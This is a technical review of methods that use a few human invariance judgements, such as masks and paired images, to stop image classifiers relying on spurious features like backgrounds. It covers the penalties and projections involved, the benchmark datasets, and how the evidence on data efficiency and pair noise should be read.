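# Training Classifiers to Ignore Spurious Features with a Few Human Invariance Judgements: Evidence on Data Efficiency and Noise

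## What the judgements are and what they are meant to fix

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to assign a class to a new picture, but it can learn to rely on the wrong features. Suppose the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the training photographs show nearly all the waterbirds against water and nearly all the landbirds against land. A classifier can then score well by recognising the background, but it will misclassify a duck in a wood. The background is a *spurious feature* here because it predicts the label in the training data but should not decide the prediction, since the link can break elsewhere. Researchers call this link a *spurious correlation*. One remedy is to have someone who knows that the task is about birds state, for a small number of examples, that the background should not matter. This is an *invariance judgement*, a statement that some variation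 in an input should leave the prediction unchanged. Training can then penalise the classifier when its prediction depends on the background.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) turned the bird case into a dataset, Waterbirds, by combining photographs of birds with photographs of landscapes. According to *Mind the GAP* (2024), the 4,795 training images are made up of 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. A rule based only on the scenery would classify 95% of them correctly. Ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM) chooses the model parameters that minimise average error on the training data, with no correction for spurious features, and the 56 waterbirds on land have little more than 1% of the weight in that average.

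Average test accuracy can hide the damage in the same way. Researchers therefore split the data into *groups*, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and report *worst-group accuracy*, the lowest accuracy in any group. In the experiments of Sagawa and colleagues, an ordinarily trained network classified 97.3% of test images correctly overall but only 60.0% in its worst group. The same network classified the training images correctly in every group, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem.

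### Why class labels cannot settle which feature to trust

In a variant of the dataset, Waterbirds-100, every training waterbird appears on water and every training landbird on land, so a classifier can fit the training set perfectly using either the bird or the background. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) uses it for two tasks, naming the bird and naming the background. The two tasks have the same training images and labels, but opposite correct answers for a waterbird on land, so no method that receives only the labelled images could be right on both. Which feature a network learns in this situation depends on which is easier to learn, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in their survey, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, and the background is often easier than the bird.

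A few exceptions to the correlation help, but missing examples are only part of the problem. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a numerical example with one feature that is a cause of the label and one that is an effect of it. The cause, X1, varies at random with variance σ². The label Y, here a number, equals X1 plus noise of the same variance. The effect, X2, equals Y plus noise of variance 1. When σ² = 10, the best prediction from X1 alone is X1, with a mean squared error of 10. The best prediction from both features is X1/11 + 10·X2/11, with an error of 10/11, so ordinary training puts ten times as much weight on the effect as on the cause. The joint rule is better as long as the relation between X2 and Y stays the same. If that relation changes, the joint rule's error can grow without limit, while the error of the rule based on X1 stays at 10.

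More data from the same source would not reveal the difference, because with Gaussian noise, a chain that runs the other way, from X2 through Y to X1, can produce exactly the same joint distribution of the three variables. Arjovsky and colleagues instead compare several environments. When σ² rises from 10 to 20, the weight on X1 in the rule that uses X1 alone stays at 1, while the weights in the joint rule change. With an invariance judgement, someone who knows how the data arose supplies the missing information by saying that X2 should not count.

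*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) formally defines the property a classifier needs to satisfy such a judgement. Let Z be the information that should not influence the prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed the same. A predictor f has *counterfactual invariance* to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all z and z′, except in cases of probability zero. In the bird example, X(z) and X(z′) show the same bird in the same pose against different backgrounds.

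An ordinary dataset never contains both versions of an input, X(z) and X(z′). Veitch and colleagues therefore derive consequences of invariance that are testable in ordinary data. For instance, if the label is a cause of the input, an invariant predictor's output must be statistically independent of Z among examples with the same label. Checking this requires a record of Z, and a predictor can pass the check without being invariant. A pair of pictures made to show both versions comes closer to a direct test of invariance.

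Invariance alone does not make a classifier good, since one that gives every picture the same answer is perfectly invariant. The judgements therefore supplement the class labels and cannot replace them. Invariance can also make predictions worse. Veitch and colleagues give the example of predicting how many "helpful" votes a product review will receive, where Z is the reviewer's sentiment. A very enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which readers may find more helpful for that reason. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment has to ignore this detail too, even where it would improve predictions in every setting. In their view, the analyst has to decide whether a given dependence counts as spurious, with the application in mind.

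### Masks, pairs and verdicts

A *mask* marks the parts of one input that should, or should not, influence the prediction. For a photo of a bird, it can be an exact outline of the bird or a bounding box, which is quicker to draw but includes some background at the corners. Petryk, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification*, class outlines and boxes as expensive and labels for the whole image as slightly less so, but give no annotation times. The expense is a reason to use few masks, and *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* uses boxes for a random 1% of the Waterbirds-100 training images, or about 48 pictures. Petryk and colleagues avoid drawing masks by giving CLIP, a pretrained model of images and text, a phrase such as "a photo of a bird" and using the regions that it associates with the phrase as a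 soft mask. One phrase then serves for the whole dataset, but the mask is less precise because the map has only 7 by 7 cells, each covering a square of 32 by 32 pixels.

An *invariance pair* is two inputs meant to share everything relevant to the label and differ only in the spurious feature. The effort needed to make one depends on where the second input comes from. Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025), in *GRIT*, mention tissue samples from one patient under different microscopes, where most of the effort goes into the second measurement. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, made pairs in three ways. For handwritten digits, a program changed the colour, so a single instruction could produce any number of pairs. For birds, they pasted the same bird onto another background, which requires a mask, made by a person or a program, that separates the bird from its surroundings.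 For portraits, they instructed an image-editing model to change the person's gender and keep the hair colour.

The number of pairs is a poor measure of human effort. The 124 pairs that Surner and colleagues use for Waterbirds-100 all reflect a single decision that scenery should not matter.

A *yes-or-no verdict* requires the least effort from the person, who looks at a feature the model appears to use and judges whether it should matter. The answer takes one click, but it provides only one bit of information. Everything else, such as where the feature is and how far it extends, has to come from the display. If the display misrepresents what the model does, a correct answer about the displayed feature is of little use.

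These differ from *group labels*, which record the value of the spurious feature for each example ("this bird is on land") but not how that value should affect the prediction. Methods that balance the groups usually need group labels for the whole training set. In Waterbirds-100, even a full set of labels would not help these methods, because two of the four groups are empty.

The word "rationale" causes confusion because researchers use it for three different things: two are computed from a model, and the third is a human judgement. A *saliency map* scores how much each pixel contributed to the output, for example by taking the gradient of the output with respect to that pixel. The *rationale matrix* that Surner and colleagues use is computed from a network's internal features. The last layer computes the score for each class as a weighted sum of these features, and the matrix lists the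 terms of that sum, feature value times weight, for every feature and every class. Suppose one feature responds to webbed feet and has the value 2, another responds to expanses of blue and has the value 1, and their weights for "waterbird" are 0.5 and 3. Their contributions are then 1 and 3. With the same bird on land, the contributions might be 1 and 0. Comparing the two cases shows that most of the original score came from the blue, but not where in the picture the blue was. A *highlight* is the set of words in a text that a person marks as the reason for its label, in effect a mask over the words.

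### Three errors that share the name of noise

A *wrong class label* is an error in the training data, such as a landbird labelled as a waterbird. A pair that shows this bird over water and over land is still correct. Surner and colleagues therefore discuss label errors and flawed pairs separately, and evidence that a method copes with mislabelled images does not show that it copes with bad judgements.

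*Pair noise* is any difference between the members of a pair other than the intended one. It occurs in Surner and colleagues' portraits, where changing the gender tends to change the hair style too, and the editing leaves artefacts. Bai and colleagues write the difference between the two members, measured in a network's internal features, as u + ξ. Here u lies in the directions that the prediction should ignore, and ξ is the pair noise, assumed to be random with mean zero and equal strength in all directions. Noise of this kind does less harm as the number of pairs grows. An editing model that altered the hair in the same way every time would break the assumption, and adding more pairs would not remove the resulting error.

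A *false judgement* declares a relevant feature irrelevant. For example, an annotator who wrongly believed that the beak doesn't help identify the kind of bird could supply a flawless pair of pictures, identical except for the beak. The more exact the pair, the more effectively training would remove a useful cue. A mask that leaves out the bird's feet does similar harm. Systematic pair noise can also remove a useful cue, even when the annotator's judgement is correct.

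It is sometimes unclear whether a judgement is true or false. Habitat does carry information about birds in the wild, and Bai and colleagues point out that removing a feature with an unstable link to the label may lower accuracy on data like the training data. Whether the classifier should rely on the scenery depends on where it will be used.

### The datasets

Most of the image experiments use a handful of datasets, all with a spurious feature that the researchers know in advance.

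| Dataset | Task | Spurious feature | Link in training | At test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColoredMNIST | digit 0–4 or 5–9 | red or green ink | colour matches the label in 80% and 90% of cases (two environments) | matches in 10% |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land behind the bird | 95% match | each class split evenly between backgrounds |
| Waterbirds-100 | the same | the same | 100% match | all four groups present |
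| CelebA | blond hair or not | gender | 94% of blond people are women | much as in training |
| UrbanCars | urban or country car | background, and an object beside the car | 95% match for each | balanced |

Arjovsky and colleagues built ColoredMNIST so that colour predicts the label better than the digit does in training. They give digits 0–4 one label and digits 5–9 the other, flip a quarter of the labels at random, and then choose colours so that the colour usually matches the resulting label in training. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduces the problem to two bits, one for the digit and one for the colour. The digit bit is right 75% of the time in both training and test, while the colour bit is right 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% at test. A classifier that ignores colour therefore has an expected accuracy of at most 75% on the standard test,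 so 73% is close to the maximum. This limit comes from wrong class labels. Standard ColoredMNIST doesn't test the effect of wrong judgements, because a recoloured digit differs from the original only in colour.

CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, in which gender is correlated with being blond. Of the 162,770 training images, 22,880 show blond women and only 1,387 show blond men. Most of the women are not blond either, so a classifier that used only gender would predict "not blond" for everyone. The shortcut is a bias against answering "blond" when the face is male, which lowers accuracy on blond men. The test set contains only 180 blond men, according to the table in *Mind the GAP*. At an accuracy of around 75%, that sample size alone gives a standard error of about three percentage points, so small differences between methods in worst-group accuracy on CelebA mean little.

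UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and a second object. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, pasted cars onto urban or country backgrounds and put an object such as a fire plug or a cow next to each car. Each feature matches the label in 95% of training images, and the two vary independently within each class, so both match in 90.25% of images, exactly one matches in 9.5%, and neither matches in 0.25%. At 4,000 images per class, the size that *ExMap* (2024) gives, neither feature matches in about ten images per class.

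The dataset tests for a shortcoming of the collection as a whole, which may contain no information about the second feature even if every pair is correct. Li and colleagues found that existing methods often reduced reliance on one feature but increased it on the other. Worst-group accuracy hides this because it tends to reflect only the cars for which both features are misleading. Li and colleagues therefore also report how far accuracy falls when only the background is unusual, when only the object is, and when both are.

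## How a judgement enters training

A method can use an invariance judgement by adding a *penalty* to the average training error. The penalty grows when the prediction depends on the spurious feature, and training lowers the sum of the two. Methods that use a penalty differ mainly in how they measure this dependence. They use an attribution over one input when the judgement is a mask, and compare what happens inside the network for the two inputs when it is a pair. A method can also leave the training objective unchanged and delete the spurious feature from the classifier's inputs before training.

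### Penalising attributions under a mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use the *input gradient* as their attribution. For each pixel, this is the rate at which the model's output changes when the pixel changes slightly. A person supplies a mask A, with Aₙⱼ = 1 if dimension j of example n should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. For a photograph of a bird, the ones would cover everything outside the bird. Training then minimises

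L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k for example n, and yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The term before λ₁ is cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error, and the term with λ₂ penalizes large parameters θ. The judgement enters through the term with λ₁, which sums the squared gradients at every marked pixel. An example without a mask adds nothing to this term, so a person can annotate a few examples and leave the other rows of A at zero. Ross and colleagues advise choosing λ₁ so that the classification error and the gradient penalty have similar magnitudes. In most of their experiments, that value was 1,000.

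Ross and colleagues could have used the same mask to enlarge the gradients on the bird. They decided against this because nobody knows in advance how large those gradients should be. When a model is confident about a picture, a slight change to the bird should hardly alter the output, so a small gradient there may be right. The gradient on an irrelevant pixel, however, should always be zero.

They penalise the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes, because it worked best in practice. The two-class case suggests a reason. Let s be the difference between the two class scores and p the probability of one class. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of s. At p = 0.99 that factor is about 0.01, so a confident model could rely heavily on the background and incur almost no penalty. For the summed log probabilities the factor is 1 − 2p, which is −0.98 at p = 0.99,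 so the penalty stays close to full strength. It vanishes at p = 0.5, where the model is undecided.

Ross and colleagues prefer to discourage the model from using marked pixels rather than delete them, because masks may be imprecise even when people draw them. A marked pixel can still influence the prediction if it lowers the classification error by enough, and λ₁ determines how much is enough. They also reject a single list of irrelevant dimensions for the whole dataset, since many features matter only in particular examples.

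To demonstrate the penalty, they made images of 5 by 5 pixels that a network can classify by either of two rules: the four corners have the same colour, or the three middle pixels of the top row all have different colours. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. With the corners marked as irrelevant, it switched to the top-row rule, though over a wide range of intermediate settings it used a mixture of both. The switch needed roughly 1,000 masked examples, but only 50 when every training batch included some. Training updates the parameters on one batch at a time, here of 256 images, and fewer than half of the batches would have contained any of the 50 if they had been scattered at random.

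The same loss can work without masks from a person. Ross and colleagues train a network normally, mark the input dimensions with the largest gradients, and train another network with a penalty on those dimensions. They repeat this, adding to the marks each time, until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then picks the model whose explanations make the most sense. The expert therefore judges whole models and doesn't have to mask individual images. On the small coloured images, the first network used the corners, the second used the top row, and the third had no usable rule left.

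However, an input gradient describes only small changes. A model's output could be almost flat around a photograph of a duck on water and around one of the same duck in a wood, so the penalty would be low at both, even if the output differed between them. Later mask methods replace the gradient with other attributions, such as a network's attention map, but they also process one image at a time. Surner and colleagues estimate that penalties of this type roughly double the training time.

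### Comparing the two members of a pair

A pair contains the large change itself, and the simplest way to use the pair is to compare the model's outputs for its two members. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*, group training examples that have the same label and show the same object, such as several photographs of one person. They penalise the variance of the *logits*, the class scores before conversion to probabilities, within each group. For a group of two, the variance of a logit f is (f(x) − f(x′))²/4. Examples without a partner add nothing to the penalty. Nobody has to name the spurious feature, because anything that varies within a group, such as posture, rotation or image quality, counts as irrelevant. Penalising the difference between a model's outputs for the two members of a pair enforces *prediction consistency*.

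Inputs with different features can produce the same output. For example, a network might have two features in its last layer, with weights (1, 1) for class 1 and (−1, −1) for class 2. Inputs with features (2, 3) and (5, 0) would then both have logits 5 and −5. If these two inputs formed a pair, the change of background would have changed both features, but the effects on the logits would have cancelled. Training for prediction consistency would correct nothing, although another background might change the features by amounts that do not cancel.

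The change shows up in the rationale matrix, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Domain Generalization via Rationale Invariance*. Its entry for feature j and class k is Rⱼₖ = zⱼWⱼₖ, the feature's value multiplied by its weight for that class. They argue that comparing features alone ignores the weights, even though a large feature with a tiny weight hardly affects the result, and that comparing logits captures only the totals.

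Chen and colleagues' penalty on the matrix needs no pairs. It is the squared distance between each example's matrix and the mean matrix for its class, averaged over the batch. To avoid recomputing the mean over the whole dataset, they keep a running mean and move it a little towards the batch mean at every step. The penalty is meant to make the classifier label all members of a class for the same reasons. They designed it for data from several sources, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches, where a cue common to all the sources is more likely to be relevant. In Waterbirds-100 it would probably backfire, because the mean matrix for waterbirds would include the contribution of the water, and the penalty would pull each example's matrix towards that mean.

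*Logit attribution matching* (LAM) brings pairs in. Gao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency Regularization for Domain Generalization with Logit Attribution Matching*, take a pair with class label y and compare only the contributions to the logit for y:

r = Σⱼ (zⱼWⱼᵧ − z′ⱼWⱼᵧ)² = Σⱼ (zⱼ − z′ⱼ)² Wⱼᵧ²

The version on the right shows that training can lower the penalty either by reducing the weights of features that differ between the members or by changing the earlier layers so that heavily weighted features agree. If r is small, the two logits for class y must be close, because r is at least their squared difference divided by the number of features. Close logits don't guarantee a small r, as the cancelling pair above shows.

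Gao and colleagues restrict the comparison to one class because an edited picture often preserves information about only one class. Suppose a photograph shows a giraffe with a small zebra behind it. Pasting the giraffe onto a new background removes the zebra. If the penalty required equal logits for every class, it would train the network to ignore zebras. Gao and colleagues tested this by adding a second animal to the background of every picture in a wildlife dataset. Penalties that matched whole vectors of features, logits or probabilities now did worse than adding the edited pictures to the training set, while LAM still did better. The problem largely disappears when there are only two classes.

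The simplest way to use a pair is to add the edited picture to the training data as an extra labelled example, which needs no new loss. This trains the network to give both pictures the same label, but does not directly require it to give them the same score or to classify them for the same reasons.

The table shows how several penalties are calculated for the small network, with an added third feature whose weight is 0 for both classes. In every pair, one member has features (2, 3, 0), and the column heading gives the features of the other.

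| Penalty | (2, −3, 0) | (5, 0, 0) | (2, 3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| squared difference in features | 36 | 18 | 16 |
| squared difference in logits, both classes | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| logit attribution matching, class 1 | 36 | 18 | 0 |
| squared distance between rationale matrices | 72 | 36 | 0 |

Feature matching penalises the change from 0 to 4 even though neither class uses that feature. Logit matching misses the change that cancels out. Comparing contributions avoids both faults, but it is stricter than Veitch and colleagues' definition of counterfactual invariance, which requires only equal outputs. If pair noise causes some of the feature changes, penalising differences in every contribution will also penalise harmless variation.

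### Invariance Pair Guidance

The method of Surner and colleagues, Invariance Pair Guidance (IPG), compares the complete rationale matrices of the two members, for all classes. For a batch of n pairs the *alignment loss* is

L_A = (1/n) Σᵢ ‖Rᵢ − R′ᵢ‖

where the double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Take the pair with features (2, 3) and (2, −3), and the class weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from before. The matrix for (2, 3) has the rows (2, −2) and (3, −3). The matrix for (2, −3) has the rows (2, −2) and (−3, 3). They differ only in the second row, by (6, −6), so the distance is √(36 + 36) = √72, or about 8.5. The logits change from (5, −5) to (−1, 1), and the predicted class flips from 1 to 2.

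A network could bring this loss to zero by giving every input the same matrix, for instance by setting all its features to zero. Surner and colleagues therefore add a term that keeps different classes apart:

L_U = (1/2n²) Σ_Q Σᵢⱼ [yᵢ ≠ yⱼ] · max(0, m − ‖Qᵢ − Qⱼ‖)

The square bracket equals 1 if pairs i and j have different class labels and 0 otherwise. Q stands first for the matrices R of the pairs' first members, then for the matrices R′ of their second members. The term adds a penalty for any two inputs from different classes whose matrices are closer together than a margin m. With m = 0.1, the value for Waterbirds-100, a waterbird and a landbird whose matrices are 0.04 apart add 0.06 to the sum, and those whose matrices are 0.1 or more apart add nothing. IPG therefore requires a class label for each pair as well as the pair. The *corrective loss* L_C is the sum of L_A and L_U.

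The usual next step would be to add L_C to the classification loss with a fixed weight. But a strong spurious feature can produce a classification gradient that overwhelms the penalty, and Surner and colleagues report that a version without their scaling did far worse on ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds-100. IPG instead updates the parameters twice in every training step:

1. It takes a batch of pairs, computes the gradient g_C of the corrective loss, and updates the parameters with it.
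2. It takes a batch of ordinary labelled examples, computes the gradient of the classification loss at the new parameters, rescales this gradient, and updates the parameters again.

The rescaling depends on the *disagreement rate* δ, the fraction of pairs in the batch whose two members receive different predicted classes. If δ is at or above a threshold τ, IPG rescales the classification gradient to length α‖g_C‖, where α is below 1. For example, if g_C has length 2 and α is 0.1, the classification gradient ends up with length 0.2, whether its original length was 0.05 or 50. If δ is below τ, IPG shortens the classification gradient only if it is more than twice as long as g_C. In this case, a small minimum length keeps learning from stopping if g_C approaches zero. The rescaling never changes the direction of the classification gradient.

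The disagreement rate is a much coarser measure than the alignment loss, which keeps pushing a pair's rationale matrices together after the predictions agree. If training reduces the second feature's weights in the example from 1 and −1 to 0.6 and −0.6, the input (2, −3) has logits 0.2 and −0.2. The classifier then puts both members of the pair in class 1, and the pair no longer counts towards δ. But their rationale matrices are still about 5.1 apart, and a slightly larger change in the second feature would flip the prediction again.

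In practice the threshold matters less than this description suggests. For ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds-100, Surner and colleagues set τ to 0. The disagreement rate δ cannot be negative, so it is never below τ, and the classification gradient always has length α‖g_C‖. On these two datasets, δ therefore has no influence on training, and IPG only keeps the lengths of the two gradients in a fixed ratio. For CelebA they list a τ of 0.001. With 128 pairs in a batch, the smallest disagreement rate above zero is 1/128, or about 0.008, so the looser rule applies only when every pair in the batch agrees. Their settings tolerate substantial disagreement only for the reversed Waterbirds-100 task, in which the network names the background and τ is 0.5.

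Tying one gradient to the other is risky because the network would almost stop learning to classify if g_C became very short while the strict rule applied. The alignment loss makes this less likely because it uses the plain distance between two matrices rather than the squared distance. The derivative of the plain distance with respect to the matrices' difference has length 1 until they coincide, whereas the derivative of the squared distance shrinks toward zero as they approach each other.

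Surner and colleagues report that the extra update makes training take 1 + 2B_I/B_D times as long, where B_I is the number of pairs in a batch and B_D the number of ordinary examples. Their main experiments use 128 of each, which triples the training time. Using 32 pairs per batch instead reduces this to 1.5 times, with nearly the same accuracy.

### Removing directions before fitting

*Noisy counterfactual matching* (NCM) uses the same judgements, in the form of invariance pairs, to change the features that the classifier receives, rather than to regularise rationales or any other attribution. In *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025) apply it to a frozen pretrained network and train only a linear classifier on the network's features.

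For each pair, let d be the difference between the two feature vectors. A linear classifier with weights w gives both members the same score exactly when w·d = 0. Training could require this for every pair if the pairs were perfect, but the requirement is too strict when they are noisy. Suppose two pairs have differences (0.5, 6) and (−0.5, 6), where the 6 comes from the background and the ±0.5 is pair noise. Only w = (0, 0) meets the requirement for both pairs, so the classifier would lose the useful first feature along with the background.

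NCM therefore looks for the directions that the differences have in common:

1. Collect the differences as the columns of a matrix D.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of D, which finds a set of perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the differences' total squared length lies along each. Keep the r leading directions as the columns of a matrix Q.
3. Replace every feature vector z by z − Q(Qᵀz), which removes its components along those directions.
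4. Train the classifier on the new vectors, and apply the same replacement to every new input.

In the example with r = 1, the leading direction is (0, 1), so step 3 sets the second feature to zero and leaves the first unchanged. Both points in the earlier pair, (2, 3) and (2, −3), become (2, 0), and the classifier gives them the same output whatever its weights.

GRIT, the successor to NCM by Bai and colleagues, uses the same computation. The directions are the leading eigenvectors of the *pair covariance*, C = (1/k) Σ ddᵀ, where the sum runs over all k pairs. Unlike an ordinary covariance, C is computed without first subtracting the average difference, because subtracting it would remove what the pairs have in common. If all the pairs went from land to water and every difference were (0, 6), the average would also be (0, 6), and subtracting it would leave only zeros. Because the projection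 comes before fitting, it can be combined with other training objectives, including those designed to balance groups.

Prediction consistency uses the same matrix C in a different way. For a linear classifier with a single score, it minimises

R(w) + λ wᵀCw

where R is the classification loss. With the two noisy pairs above, C has the entries 0.25 and 36 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the penalty is λ(0.25w₁² + 36w₂²). It presses hardest on the background feature but also presses on the useful one. Bai and colleagues show that this holds generally under their model of pair noise. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, it adds λσ²‖w‖² to the penalty on average, which discourages all weights alike. Someone who raises λ to suppress the last traces of the background therefore also suppresses more of the useful information. At a low λ the classifier can keep using the background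 if that helps it fit the training data.

GRIT does not penalize the directions it keeps, so pair noise harms it differently. Noise tilts the estimated directions away from the true ones, and the projection then removes a little useful information and leaves behind a little of the spurious feature.

Bai and colleagues use a slightly different version of prediction consistency in their experiments from the one in their formula. It penalises changes in each of the two logits, although the predicted class depends only on the difference between them. Raising both logits equally would incur a penalty without changing any prediction. They note that what they prove about the single-score formula therefore does not carry over directly to the procedure they tested.

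The user has to choose r. Too small a value leaves some of the spurious feature available, and too large a value removes useful information. The number of spurious features a person would name is a poor guide to r. UrbanCars has only two, the background and an object, but in a pretrained network with 512 features, it took 151 directions to account for 90% of the squared length of the background differences and 166 for the object differences. The leading directions of the two sets also overlapped strongly. Bai and colleagues chose r by accuracy on validation data, so what they removed depended on that data as well as on the pairs.

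When several kinds of pair are mixed, the decomposition gives more influence to those with larger differences. In UrbanCars, changing the background produced an average squared difference of 61.0, while changing the object produced 16.2. With equal numbers of both kinds, the object pairs supply only about 21% of the total squared difference. Two judgements that a person considers equally important can therefore have very unequal effects on which directions GRIT removes first.

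The choice between a penalty and a projection depends partly on how to treat imperfect judgements. Ross and colleagues keep the marked pixels available in case the mask is wrong, and Surner and colleagues also present keeping the network's full input as an advantage of IPG. NCM and GRIT delete information, but only after pooling all the pairs, so random errors in single pairs have less effect. Pooling does not remove an error that recurs in every pair, and the projection then makes that error permanent.

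The methods also differ in which parts of the network they train. NCM and GRIT train only a linear classifier on fixed features, so the bird and the background must already occupy different directions in those features. If one direction carries both, removing it loses information about the bird that the classifier cannot recover. The penalty on input gradients and IPG also train the earlier layers, which may learn to separate the bird from the background. However, these two methods compute additional gradients at every training step, whereas NCM and GRIT need one decomposition before ordinary training begins.

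## Experiments that vary the number of judgements

Surner and colleagues tested how the number of judgements affects IPG by training classifiers with 40, 124, 388 and 1,208 pairs on each of their three datasets. The table gives means and standard deviations over ten runs, in per cent. The ColoredMNIST column shows accuracy on the standard test, where a classifier that ignores colour has an expected accuracy of at most 75%. The other two columns show worst-group accuracy. The first row shows ordinary training, for which Surner and colleagues took the figures from earlier publications.

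| Pairs | ColoredMNIST | Waterbirds-100 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 16.1 ± 0.8 | 37.9 ± 1.7 | 47.8 ± 3.7 |
| 40 | 67.6 ± 1.5 | 83.9 ± 1.2 | 67.5 ± 8.5 |
| 124 | 71.2 ± 0.6 | 86.3 ± 1.9 | 66.8 ± 8.7 |
| 388 | 72.1 ± 1.2 | 86.9 ± 0.8 | 73.2 ± 6.2 |
| 1,208 | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 87.0 ± 0.5 | 74.7 ± 8.1 |

Forty pairs bring most of the improvement. On ColoredMNIST, training with 1,208 pairs raises accuracy by 56.7 points over ordinary training, and 40 pairs are enough for 51.5 of those points, or 91%. The share is 94% on Waterbirds-100 and 73% on CelebA. Surner and colleagues tested no number of pairs between 0 and 40, where accuracy rises fastest, so on Waterbirds-100 ten pairs might do almost as well as 40 or might do very little. They also tuned the settings on validation data that exposed the spurious feature, so the pairs were not the only source of information about it.

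### The claim that 124 pairs are enough

Surner and colleagues conclude that IPG performs robustly with as few as 124 pairs on all three datasets. This fits the results on ColoredMNIST and Waterbirds-100, where 124 pairs bring 97% and 99% of the gain. On CelebA, the result with 124 pairs was 66.8%, slightly lower than with 40 pairs and 7.9 points lower than with 1,208. The standard deviation was 8.7 points, so a single run could easily end at 58% or 75%. Surner and colleagues used 1,208 pairs for their main CelebA result.

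Results on CelebA vary so much between runs that it is hard to tell how much additional pairs help. The means over ten runs at 124 and 1,208 pairs differ by 7.9 points, and their standard errors (the standard deviation divided by √10) are about 2.8 and 2.6 points. If the runs are independent, the difference has a standard error of about 3.8 points. The difference is only about twice that, which is weak evidence that the extra pairs helped. On ColoredMNIST, the same increase in pairs gives a gain of only 1.6 points, but the standard error is about 0.25, so the gain is much more certain.

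More pairs did not make the CelebA results steadier either. The standard deviation on CelebA was 8.5 points at 40 pairs and still 8.1 at 1,208, whereas on Waterbirds-100 it fell from 1.9 at 124 pairs to 0.5 at 1,208. One possible reason is the pair noise in the edited portraits. Another is the learning rate, which controls the size of each parameter update. Surner and colleagues set it to 0.008 on CelebA, 80 times the value they used on Waterbirds-100, and large updates can make training unstable. The sweep cannot separate these explanations.

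### Why a percentage of the training data misleads

Surner and colleagues often express the number of pairs as a percentage of the training data. A set of 124 pairs is 2.6% of Waterbirds-100 but 0.08% of CelebA, which has about 34 times as many training images. For 1,208 pairs, the percentages are 25.2% and 0.7%. In their comparisons with other methods, they kept the pairs below 4%, which allowed 1,208 pairs on ColoredMNIST and CelebA but only 124 on Waterbirds-100.

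The number of pairs matters to whoever has to make them, because making 124 takes the same effort whatever the size of the training set. Requiring pairs equal to 3% of the training set would mean making 144 for Waterbirds-100 and nearly 4,900 for CelebA. Nothing in IPG suggests that the number needed grows in proportion to the training set. IPG draws a separate batch of pairs at every training step, so adding ordinary images does not make the pairs any rarer in training.

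### How often training uses each judgement

A few pairs can have a large influence because training reuses them many times. In the main Waterbirds-100 experiment, the 4,795 images come in batches of 128, so each pass through the data takes 38 steps and all ten passes take 380. Every step also uses a batch of 128 pairs. Each of the 124 pairs therefore appears about 390 times, while an ordinary image appears ten times. By the same calculation, each of 1,208 pairs appears about 560 times on ColoredMNIST and about 1,350 times on CelebA. With only 124 pairs, each would appear about 13,000 times on CelebA.

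Despite so much repetition, the network's invariance on Waterbirds-100 was not limited to the repeated pairs, since its high worst-group accuracy was measured on new images. Repetition could do more harm on CelebA, because any unintended change in an edited portrait recurs each time the pair does. The number of repetitions seems to matter little within the range that Surner and colleagues tested. When they reduced the batch from 128 pairs to 32, each Waterbirds-100 pair appeared only about 98 times, but worst-group accuracy was 86.6%, compared with 86.3% for the larger batch.

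How often training uses the annotations also mattered in Ross and colleagues' experiment. Their small network needed masks for 5% of the dataset (about 1,000 images) to abandon the corner rule, but for only 0.2% (50 images) when every batch included some masked images. If masks are spread at random, 1,000 of them put about 13 masked images in each batch, while 50 are too few to reach every batch. The network therefore needed 1,000 masks partly because of how Ross and colleagues composed the batches.

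Neither figure is a good guide to how many masks photographs would need. The masks in this experiment mark the same four corner pixels in every image, so the other 49 add no information to the first. In photographs of birds, the background has a different outline in each image.

### Masks when labelled images are scarce

There is less evidence about how the number of masks affects results on photographs. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* tests only one amount on Waterbirds-100, bounding boxes for 1% of the training images, or about 48 boxes. Averaged over four runs, two penalties improved worst-group accuracy both for naming the bird and for naming the background. We cannot tell from a single amount whether ten boxes would have been enough or whether 480 would have helped much more.

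Other experiments vary the size of the training set to test whether masks can make up for missing labels. In an appendix, Ross and colleagues do this with their small coloured images. The network needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy with labels alone, but fewer than 100 with masks that penalised every pixel except the corners. Both classification rules remained valid in this test, so it measures how many examples the network needs, not whether it can overcome a spurious feature.

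Which pixels the mask penalised also mattered. Penalising only the corners reduced accuracy until the training set was large enough. That mask prevents the model from using the easier rule, but the model must still find the harder one among the other 21 pixels. A mask that penalised everything except the three relevant pixels in the top row improved accuracy at every training set size. Ross and colleagues suggest that the top-row rule is harder because three pixels can have three different colours in 24 ways, while four corners can match in only four.

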